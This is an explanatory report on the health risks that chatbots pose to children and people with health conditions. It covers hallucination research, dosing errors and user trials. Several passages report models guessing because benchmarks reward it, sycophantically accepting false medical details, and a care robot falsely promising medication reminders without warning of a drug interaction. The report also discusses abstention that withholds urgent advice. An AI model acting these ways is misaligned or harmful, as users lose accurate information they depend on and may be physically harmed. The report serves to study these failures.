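# Risks of using large language models with children and people with health conditions

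## Who uses these systems, and what makes children and people with health conditions more exposed?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and so do a growing number of health assistants, companion apps, toys and robots. Children use these systems for homework and company. Adults ask them about symptoms, lab results and medicines, often before seeing a doctor. Usually nobody with medical or educational training takes part in these conversations.

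Researchers worry about three kinds of harm. A model can invent facts. It can treat people differently because of who they are, or strengthen its users' existing prejudices. The company behind it can store, misuse or leak the personal information that people type in. These harms can affect anyone, but they tend to be more serious for children and people with health conditions, for reasons that vary considerably from person to person.

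### From training to product

Developers build a model in stages. They first collect an enormous quantity of text from web pages, books, forum posts and scientific papers. The model receives part of a passage and predicts the next piece. Software then compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make the correct continuation more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is still poor at conversation. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

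People write sample answers and rate the program's attempts, and developers adjust the numbers again to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Automatic graders now do part of the rating. A chatbot's politeness, refusals and reassuring tone come largely from this second round of training.

The company then turns the model into a product. It writes standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, for example to act as a patient tutor for ten-year-olds. It adds filters that screen the user's messages and the model's replies, and it may connect the model to a search engine, a store of earlier conversations or the user's medical records. As a result, two products that run on the same model can behave quite differently. Children and Screens, an American nonprofit that studies digital media and child development, points out that risks to children can enter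 at different stages of development. A model trained on adult material will tend to answer in adult ways, and without proper human feedback it may respond unsuitably in everyday conversation. Some children's products put extra filters between the child and a general model, but these filters don't change how the model was trained.

Safety depends a good deal on whether a qualified person checks the model's answers before the user sees them. Nobody does this for general chatbots or for consumer health assistants, which draw on a person's own records and fitness data. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians tested that product extensively before release, but no physician reads an answer before the user does. Companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, play a friend, a partner or a fictional character and aim for a continuing relationship, also with no professional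 involved. In toys and social robots, the model speaks through a device such as a plush animal or a machine in a care home. A parent or care worker may be in the room, but they hear the answer at the same time as the child or resident and can only react afterward.

Tools for clinicians are the exception. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes Margie Albers, a family physician in Miles City, Montana, who uses one program to draft her visit notes and another, OpenEvidence, to check guidelines. The output goes to her, and she can correct it before it affects a patient.

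Young people who use AI for their mental health often use tools made for other purposes. In *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026), two clinical psychologists and a child psychiatrist, note that most teenagers use general-purpose tools not designed or validated for mental health support. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* reports on a survey of more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24, which the suicide-prevention charity ran with the firm Surgo Health. In the survey, 12% of respondents had used generative AI for their mental health, and 69% of those had used tools meant for something else.

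A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. The National Academy of Medicine's *Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) describes a user who asked for the paper behind a claim about tick behavior and received a complete reference, with real experts as authors, to a paper that does not exist. *Model bias* is a systematic difference in a model's answers between groups of people that the facts do not justify, such as advising a rich patient to get a scan and a poor patient with identical symptoms to wait. *Bias amplification* is an increase in bias, either from the training data to the model's answers or in people's own judgment after they use the model. *Personal data* is information that relates to an identifiable person, such as a name, a blood test or a recording of a child's voice. *Autonomous deployment*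 is use in which no qualified person checks the model's answers or actions before they reach the user. By that definition, autonomous deployment is already the norm everywhere outside the clinicians' tools.

### How many people use them

The most recent national figures for American children come from Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, which surveyed a representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one. Among teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. Most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13. The survey asked about chatbots and companions and included no one under 9, so its results don't cover the small children for whom companies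 make talking toys.

NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 90% of the 5,500 pupils in a survey by The Jed Foundation (JED) had used a chatbot, and that nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for companionship or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that these pupils attended 21 schools and districts that had enrolled with JED, so they are not a national sample. Broader samples give much lower figures for emotional use. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, put it at 12% of American teenagers, based on a Pew Research Center survey in the autumn of 2025. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) covers a later nationwide study in which 19.2% of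 people aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, compared with 13.1% in a RAND survey a year earlier. The age ranges and questions differ, so the trend is rough. Between one in eight and one in five is a safer estimate than two-thirds, and still amounts to millions of young people.

Two independent surveys found that about a third of American adults use AI chatbots for health information. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had asked a chatbot about their physical or mental health in the past year. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report on Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons and that a quarter of all adults use them to diagnose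 symptoms. OpenAI's own survey put the figure at three in five over just three months, but OpenAI sells the product, so the independent polls are a better guide. These polls may still undercount use because, as KFF points out, search engines now put AI-written summaries at the top of their results, so many people read a model's health advice without having asked for it. The polls also count people who seek health information, a group that only partly overlaps with people who have a health condition.

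In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 40 million people worldwide ask the ordinary ChatGPT chatbot about healthcare every day. The same month, it launched ChatGPT Health, a separate product that connects to medical records and wearable devices (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*). Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) then stated that about 40 million US adults use ChatGPT Health each day, which gets both the product and the country wrong. Only a limited group had access at that point. Multiplying the product's error rate in a safety test by 40 million therefore gives a baseless number of daily victims. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to American adults in general on July 23. Its announcement said that over 300 million people ask health questions across all of ChatGPT each week, but gave no count for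 ChatGPT Health itself. Since July, use of the two has also been harder to distinguish because users can let ChatGPT consult their connected records in any conversation.

### Four parts of vulnerability

A vulnerable user is someone whom a given answer is more likely to harm because of their age, illness, dependence or circumstances. Vulnerability is a matter of degree and can be divided into four parts: how well the person can notice an error, how severely a mistake would harm them, whether they can give meaningful consent, and how much they depend on the system.

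People often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well enough to notice errors in the answers. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, ran focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten people who had sought health information online. One participant, a public health director, doubted that they knew enough "to ask the right questions", and most patients know less than a public health director. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in a research review titled *LLMs and Childhood Safety*, argue that children may also not realize that these systems have limits and biases.

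How much a wrong answer harms someone depends on their health and situation. One user OpenAI profiles, Rich Kaplan of Seattle, has a rare clotting disease and asks ChatGPT to check his medicines against over-the-counter products he plans to take. If the model missed an interaction, a healthy adult might never find out, but Kaplan could end up in the hospital.

Consent applies to both the advice users receive and the data they share. A nine-year-old can tap "agree" but cannot weigh what it means for a company to keep a conversation for years, and an adult with dementia or in an acute psychotic episode may be unable to do so either. Consent is not straightforward even for adults with full capacity. KFF found that 41% of people who use AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results, and that most of them were worried about its privacy.

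Dependence here roughly means having nobody else to ask. In JED's survey with Surgo Health, 65% said they turned to AI because they had no one they trusted to confide in, and in the study that HealthDay covered, 63% of the young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told no one about it. People in this position have no second opinion if the chatbot is wrong. It is unclear whether heavy use also worsens people's mental health. NPR reports that pupils in JED's school survey who used AI while in emotional distress had poorer mental health and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at JED, cautions that the distress may come first and lead to the AI use. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, interprets preliminary data from other researchers as a sign that each may contribute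 to the other.

An imagined case shows how the four parts work together. Someone asks a chatbot how to lose weight, and it gives the standard advice to eat somewhat fewer calories than they burn, write down every meal, and weigh themselves each morning. The first person to ask is 45, overweight and otherwise healthy. He tries the plan and either gets bored and stops or loses a few pounds. If it leaves him dizzy, he will recognize that something is wrong and eat. He understands roughly what the app records about him, and he has a doctor and a skeptical wife who may question the plan.

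The second is a 15-year-old girl with anorexia. Her illness distorts how she sees her body, so the advice looks right to her, and the daily weighing and food diary strengthen a compulsion she already has. She is underweight, and eating even less can disturb the salts in her blood and the rhythm of her heart. Anorexia can be fatal. She gave a false age when she signed up, and her parents don't know about the conversations. She talks to the model every night because she is hiding the illness from everyone else.

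The chatbot gives the same answer in both cases, and nothing in it is false, so checking the facts is not enough. An evaluator also needs to know who is asking. The chatbot often has no way to find out, since the girl has strong reasons not to mention her diagnosis. This kind of question is common. In a West Health survey with Gallup in late 2025, 59% of the adults who had used AI for health in the previous month had asked about nutrition or exercise.

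### The case for access, and an objection to the label

People have good reasons to use these systems anyway. One is that a chatbot is always available. OpenAI counted more than 580,000 health-related messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. The company also reports that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Most of any week falls outside those hours, so the figure is less striking than it sounds. Still, a parent whose child has a fever at nine in the evening can use a chatbot when the clinic is closed.

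Some people use these systems because of cost. In the KFF poll, 19% of people who use AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and the share was 32% among those with household incomes under $40,000. Others want privacy, including from their own family. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of American adults use chatbots for health topics they feel uncomfortable talking about. Someone with an opioid addiction or a violent partner may ask for help only if they don't have to give their name.

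The evidence on disability is thinner. In the National Poll on Healthy Aging's *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI*, 80% of people over 50 who had used an AI voice assistant in the past year said it helped them live independently and safely at home. This is encouraging for people who have trouble typing or getting around, but the question covered all voice assistants, including ones that do not run on a language model.

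Some of the people who gain most from these systems are also among the most at risk. KFF found that uninsured adults are about twice as likely as insured adults to have asked AI about their mental health (30% against 14%). A chatbot is more useful to people without a doctor, but they also have nobody to catch its mistakes. Only 42% of adults who used AI for mental health advice later followed up with a professional.

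Some people will object to the word "vulnerable" altogether. They will argue that applying it to everyone under 18, or to everyone with a diagnosis, is paternalistic because it treats competent people as if they could not judge for themselves, and that it gives companies an excuse to refuse them answers. A woman who has managed type 1 diabetes for thirty years knows more about insulin than most people who want to protect her. A 17-year-old who asks a chatbot to help organize her homework has little in common with a lonely nine-year-old. Rules that involve parents can also seriously harm children whose parents are the source of the problem.

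Much of this is right, and it is a reason to grade vulnerability by person, question and moment instead of by group. The woman with diabetes is very good at noticing errors about insulin, but any error she misses is just as severe, so her expertise lowers her risk without removing it. The bigger problem is that a system cannot grade vulnerability without information about the user, so its designers fall back on crude group rules such as a minimum age, which many younger children get around. To do better, they would have to ask each user for an age, a diagnosis and some history, but many people use a chatbot because they don't want to tell anyone those things.

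## Why do language models invent facts about health, and how often?

A model with a user's full medical history could still give a false answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed explanation. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the first stage of training, text prediction, makes some false statements almost unavoidable. They think later training could remove many of these, but developers mostly grade their models in a way that rewards guessing.

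### Predicting likely text

Prediction makes a model accurate about things that its training text repeats often or that follow a pattern. Thousands of pages state that insulin lowers blood sugar, so a model will rarely get this wrong. But a model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it can only get the date from a text that states it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Its training text contained many birthdays, so it could easily produce a plausible date.

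The expected number of such errors depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who found a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net. Then roughly one in five of the next butterflies should belong to a species that isn't in the net yet. Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from the first stage should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. More exactly, with at least 99% probability,

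error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. With a hundred million examples, the two middle terms together subtract only about two percentage points. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies in the text. Ordinary training keeps δ small. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly, so its δ would be large.

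Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting true statements from false ones. The sorting task uses an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and classifies each by the probability that the model assigns to it. If the model assigns the same probability to true and false birthdays, it can sort them no better than chance, and it will write false ones.

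Birthdays are an extreme case because they follow no pattern. Medicine has many regularities, so a model can often infer what an unfamiliar drug does from similar drugs. But the literature on a rare childhood disease may consist of a few papers, and the newborn dose of a seldom-used antibiotic may appear in a single table. The birthday argument probably holds fairly well for facts like these. It also assumes that the training text has no errors, but health websites do contain errors.

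### Grading that rewards guessing

After the first stage, developers could train a model to answer "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. But Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave "I don't know" no credit, the same as a wrong answer. The tenth gave it only partial credit. When "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average. Developers who tune a model for high scores on these tests therefore train it to guess when it is unsure.

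Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3.) An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average. This is −0.6 for an answer that is 60% likely to be right, so abstaining is better, and +0.6 for one that is 90% likely to be right. The break-even point is 75%. Under ordinary marking, the 60% guess would earn 0.6 points on average.

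For questions about a child's medicine, a confidence threshold of 75% would be dangerously low. At a threshold of 99%, a wrong answer loses 99 points. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally match the harm an error would do, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question and on who is asking. Their case also rests on reasoning about incentives, as they did not train a model under the new marking to see whether it hallucinates less.

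### Five kinds of error

People use "hallucination" for failures with different causes. The most familiar is the invented fact or source, such as the nonexistent paper on ticks in the previous section. Models still do this. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five recent models named a software package that does not exist when writing code. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the names. The lowest rate matched that of the best model in a 2024 study, so the best models have not improved on this task in two years. Software is very different from medicine, but the task resembles citing a paper because the model has to produce the name of something real.

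A model may also accept something false in the question. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 short patient cases, each with one made-up detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease. Physicians checked the cases before the test. Depending on the model and the instructions, the answers elaborated on the made-up detail as if it were real in 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average from 66% to 44%. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words made no significant difference. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with GPT-5, which accepted the false detail 65% of the time, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. With a cautionary prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to under 8%.

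This makes sense for a text predictor, because a medical note that mentions a test normally continues as if the test exists. Training for agreeableness may add to the problem. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes models that complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to challenge them. The planted details were meant to mislead the models, and ordinary questions contain fewer such errors. Still, patients misremember drug names and misread lab reports, and few will add a cautionary prompt.

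Every sentence in an answer that omits something may be true, so omission is not strictly a hallucination, but it may well be the most dangerous of the five. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 models and 4 clinical tools on 1,100 tasks drawn from consultations between family doctors and specialists. Experts had rated the possible harm of 4,249 options for managing these patients. A doctor who simply followed the recommendations would have risked severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

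*IatroBench* (2026) found the same pattern in six models, all of which averaged more harm from omissions than from wrong statements. It scored the two separately, with zero meaning no harm, and GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for wrong statements. Claude Opus did most of the grading and also had the lowest omission score, so the ranking deserves some suspicion, but the pattern held for competing models too.

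Models can also generate false claims about the products they run in. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024), in *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, tested a commercial elder-care app on Pepper, a humanoid robot. The app passed people's words to ChatGPT and spoke the reply. It had no reminder function, but when testers asked it in German to remind them to take their medication, the robot said it would do so in two hours in all 154 completed runs. It also confirmed a reminder in all 28 completed conversations that opened with a question like "Who are you?", and in 26 of them it brought up medication unprompted.

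The testers also held 36 free conversations in the role of a care-home resident. The robot confirmed a medication reminder in 28 of these. In all 28, it also agreed to remind the user to take ibuprofen with torasemide, a diuretic, without warning that the two interact dangerously. No resident took part, and Ranisch and Haltaufderheide report no injury. The likely cause is that helpful assistants usually agree to such requests, and the model cannot check what the robot can do. In pretests with ChatGPT itself, the models correctly declined the request in English but agreed to it in German, so a company that had tested only in English would have missed the problem. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide point out that conventional software could easily handle the reminders.

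The fifth kind concerns speech. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, writes a transcript piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes an answer, and it sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody spoke. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection centered on people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these were harmful, for instance because they added violence or a false claim of authority. The error rate was higher for speakers with long pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

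*CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, produced no harmful inventions on the same recordings, although it got stuck in repetitive loops on ten of them. But the original Whisper remains in wide use, and developers train other transcription programs on its output. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. *WhisperD* (2025) found that Whisper also invents words when it fails to recognize the speech of people with dementia. A health assistant that works from the transcript has nothing to compare it with, whereas a doctor who remembers the visit may notice a sentence that the patient never spoke.

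### Error rates in 2026

A model's hallucination rate depends on how it is tested. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* reports OpenAI's figure of 1.6% for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on medical questions with longer thinking switched on. The same model accepted Omar and colleagues' planted details 65% of the time.

Absolute rates for newer models are scarce. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu*, a web page that collects test results, lists figures from February 2026 for a test based on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. GPT-5.2 had a "refuted" rate of 2.37 and an "uncertain" rate of 2.78, presumably percentages of the factual claims in its answers. Baichuan-M3, a Chinese medical model, had a refuted rate of 2.45 with training aimed at factual accuracy and 4.68 without it. This slightly supports Kalai and colleagues'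 view that rewards matter.

A low rate of false claims can make answers seem more reliable than they are. If 2.37% of claims are false and an answer contains 20 claims, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.9763²⁰, or about 38%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. They probably cluster in difficult answers, so the true share of flawed answers would be lower. OpenAI now measures both the share of claims that are false and the share of answers that contain at least one false claim.

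In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI states that the share of health answers with at least one possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months, according to automatic monitors on live traffic. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate. If it was 10%, the rate would now be 2.9%, and if it was 1%, the rate would be 0.29%. With billions of health messages a week, even a rate of 0.29% would mean millions of answers with a possible factual problem.

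OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports how the models that ChatGPT then adopted performed on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A model with web access checked the answers for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors on these questions by more than 60%. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI chose all these test cases because models tend to fail on them, so the results do not show how often the models make errors on ordinary health questions.

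HealthBench graders award points for many things that physicians want in an answer, including clear communication and appropriate context, so an accurate but incomplete answer loses points too. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on the version for clinicians' questions, up from 51.8 for GPT-5.5, but this doesn't mean that a third of its answers are wrong.

Doctors also make mistakes. To compare them with its models, OpenAI had physicians write answers to health questions with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A second panel of physicians then judged 3,500 answers from the physicians and the models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the physicians and found that it missed warning signs and failed to ask for missing information less often. OpenAI was testing its own product, and written answers are only one part of a doctor's work, but the result is evidence against the idea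 that current chatbots are generally worse than doctors at answering written questions.

Tests by other researchers give higher figures, partly because they count other failures. NOHARM's 24.6% is the result for the worst system and includes omissions. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites an older study of 222 patient questions in which between 5% and 13% of answers were unsafe, but the models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are long out of date.

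### Doses for children

Children's medicine combines several of these problems. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a 2026 article on legal liability, notes that training data contain too little about children and that children's doses depend on weight, age and organ maturity. Doctors also prescribe many drugs to children outside their approved uses, with doses extrapolated from adults. Medication errors are about as common in children as in adults, but those in children have more potential to cause harm.

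Suppose a parent asks how much of an imaginary fever medicine to give a toddler who weighs 22 pounds (10 kilograms). The correct dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, so the toddler needs 150 milligrams. If the model treats the 22 as kilograms, it will answer 330 milligrams, more than double the correct dose. Even if it answers 150 milligrams, it can give the wrong number of spoonfuls if the bottle at home is stronger than the one the model used in its calculation, and both wrong answers would look normal to the parent.

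The best direct evidence comes from *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, in which GPT-5, GPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini were asked in two languages to find errors in the dose or choice of drug in 60 pediatric prescriptions. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%. GPT-4o reached 76.7% in English, although an earlier study of pediatric dosing had reported 100% for the same model. All four systems were right in both languages on only 23 of the 60 prescriptions, so a parent who compared two chatbots would often have found that they disagreed.

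These models are a generation or more old, and newer ones would probably do better. But dosing remains a weak point for patients whose doses must be calculated individually. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026), a case series from October by a team that includes specialists at two children's hospitals, reports inaccurate and inconsistent dose recommendations for patients with kidney impairment. A study of how often models get doses wrong when parents ask in their own words, with the weight missing or in the wrong unit, would be more useful than either study.

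### What retrieval, abstention and longer reasoning can fix

*Retrieval* means that the product searches documents, such as drug labels or clinical guidelines, and gives the relevant passages to the model, which then writes an answer from them. This helps with facts that are rare in the training text, because the model no longer has to reproduce them from its training. In the NOHARM test, clinical tools that use retrieval did better than general models. The general models also did better when several models worked together.

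Retrieval depends on finding the right passage and using it properly. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, draw on web pages, but Search Engine Journal reports that a Guardian investigation found inaccurate medical guidance in some of the summaries, and that Google later removed them for certain medical searches. Kalai and colleagues add that a model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful. In the toddler's case, retrieval could supply the figure of 15 milligrams per kilogram, but the model would still have to ask which bottle is in the cupboard.

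*Abstention*, or declining to answer when the odds of being right are too low, reduces false statements but can also withhold information people need. In the study of invented software packages, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the names it gave, but the lowest share of answers that contained one. The latter share was low largely because the model refused 31.5% of the requests. A health chatbot could lower its error rate in the same way and become less useful to people with nobody else to ask. If it refuses to discuss a child's overdose, it makes no false statement but may fail to tell the parent to call emergency services. In *IatroBench*, the two models ranked as most safety-trained, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, did little harm through wrong statements and considerably more through omissions. A better answer would say that the dose is uncertain and still give the urgent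 advice.

Longer reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, helps most with calculation errors. DeepSeek-V3 often miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Longer reasoning should also catch the confusion of pounds and kilograms. It helps less when the model never learned the necessary fact, such as a dose, because calculation can't supply it. On the hardest items in *HalluWorld* (2026), a general test of hallucination outside medicine, what appears to be the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6 had an error rate of 17.8%, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary version. The gap between GPT-5's 1.6% and GPT-4o's 15.8% is much larger, but those figures come from different models as well as different thinking times.

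Many users won't benefit from longer reasoning. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those account for the vast majority of use. On user-flagged conversations, Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol were especially large at very low settings, which should help someone who types a quick question about a feverish child and reads the first answer.

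## What happens when people rely on a model's health advice?

An accurate model doesn't help a patient who leaves out the decisive symptom or picks the wrong suggestion from the answer. A test that gives the model a complete written case and scores the reply can't detect either problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which people asked the questions themselves, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Those who used a chatbot were no better at deciding where to seek care than those who looked things up in their usual way, and were worse at working out what might be wrong.

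### A trial with 1,298 adults

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that people might face at home, including a cold, gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid hemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life because real patients have to work out which facts matter.

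Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions that informed the choice. The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

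When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of its responses, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models. It was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

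Chatbot users chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. Poor communication explains less of these errors, because the models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time even when given the full text. Choosing the wrong level of care is more worrying for safety than misidentifying the disease, since someone who reaches the emergency department with the wrong disease in mind will still see a doctor.

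### Where the advice got lost

The transcripts show two breakdowns. The first happened before the model had suggested anything useful. In conversations with users, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, compared with more than 90% for each model alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message lacked information the model needed. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

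The second breakdown came after the model had answered. Relevant conditions appeared in about 69% of the conversations but in at most half that share of the users' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that users went on to list. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been almost as accurate. Two users seem to have relied on the chatbot's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

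The models also made mistakes. One gave a user part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended calling the Australian emergency line. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message, though they had little to do with the problem.

Bean and colleagues highlight two participants who described the brain bleed to GPT-4o in very similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Both had mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is the classic sign of a bleed. This gave the model some reason to answer differently, but its advice to the first person was still dangerous. The other three symptoms can also mean meningitis, and a single question about how the headache began would have shown whether it was sudden.

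The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine that they were ill. Someone with real gallstones can feel where the pain is instead of reading about it, but may also be frightened or exhausted, so it is hard to say in which direction the artificial setting biased the results. The scenarios covered common conditions that the NHS website explains well, and a chatbot might compare better on a rare disease. The participants were also all adults playing the patient. A parent can't feel a toddler's symptoms, so is probably more likely to leave something out when describing them.

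The results also cast doubt on testing models with exam questions or simulated users instead of real people. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the experiment. Bean and colleagues then reran the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the humans did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

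### Chatbots that ask questions first

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable than the three they used. But more medical knowledge alone would not have fixed either breakdown, because the 2024 models already had knowledge of the relevant conditions, and their main failure was not asking users questions.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this with people who had real symptoms. The Google team recruited 13,917 Fitbit app users between June 2025 and April 2026 and randomly assigned them to one of five chatbots, all built on Google's Gemini models. One responded to whatever the user said, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these asked the standard questions that medical students learn, such as when the symptom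 started and what makes it worse, and the other two chose their own.

The interviewing chatbots were on average 27.6% more accurate than the passive one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between chatbots that used the standard questions (77.5%) and those that used their own (72.1%). Three physicians also wrote their own lists of diagnoses from the same transcripts, and the chatbots' lists were more likely to contain the diagnosis the participant had received from a healthcare provider. The physicians could not question or examine the participants, so this comparison provides little evidence of how the chatbots compare with a doctor's appointment.

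The trial is good evidence that designers can reduce the first breakdown. It is weaker evidence about the second, because Breda and colleagues counted a list as correct if the diagnosis appeared among its first five entries, and Bean's participants had trouble choosing from a list of two or three. The Google trial did not measure whether people sought the right care afterward, and it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether a newer chatbot works better than a search engine. It also relied on participants' own reports of what their doctors had told them. Even so, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, draws a similar lesson from the earlier failures, concluding that chatbots need to get much better at asking about things patients may not know are relevant.

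### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

A chatbot can also *under-triage*, or advise less urgent care than a case requires, even when it receives a full description. In February 2026, a team led by Ashwin Ramaswamy at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the first independent safety test of OpenAI's health product. The study found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

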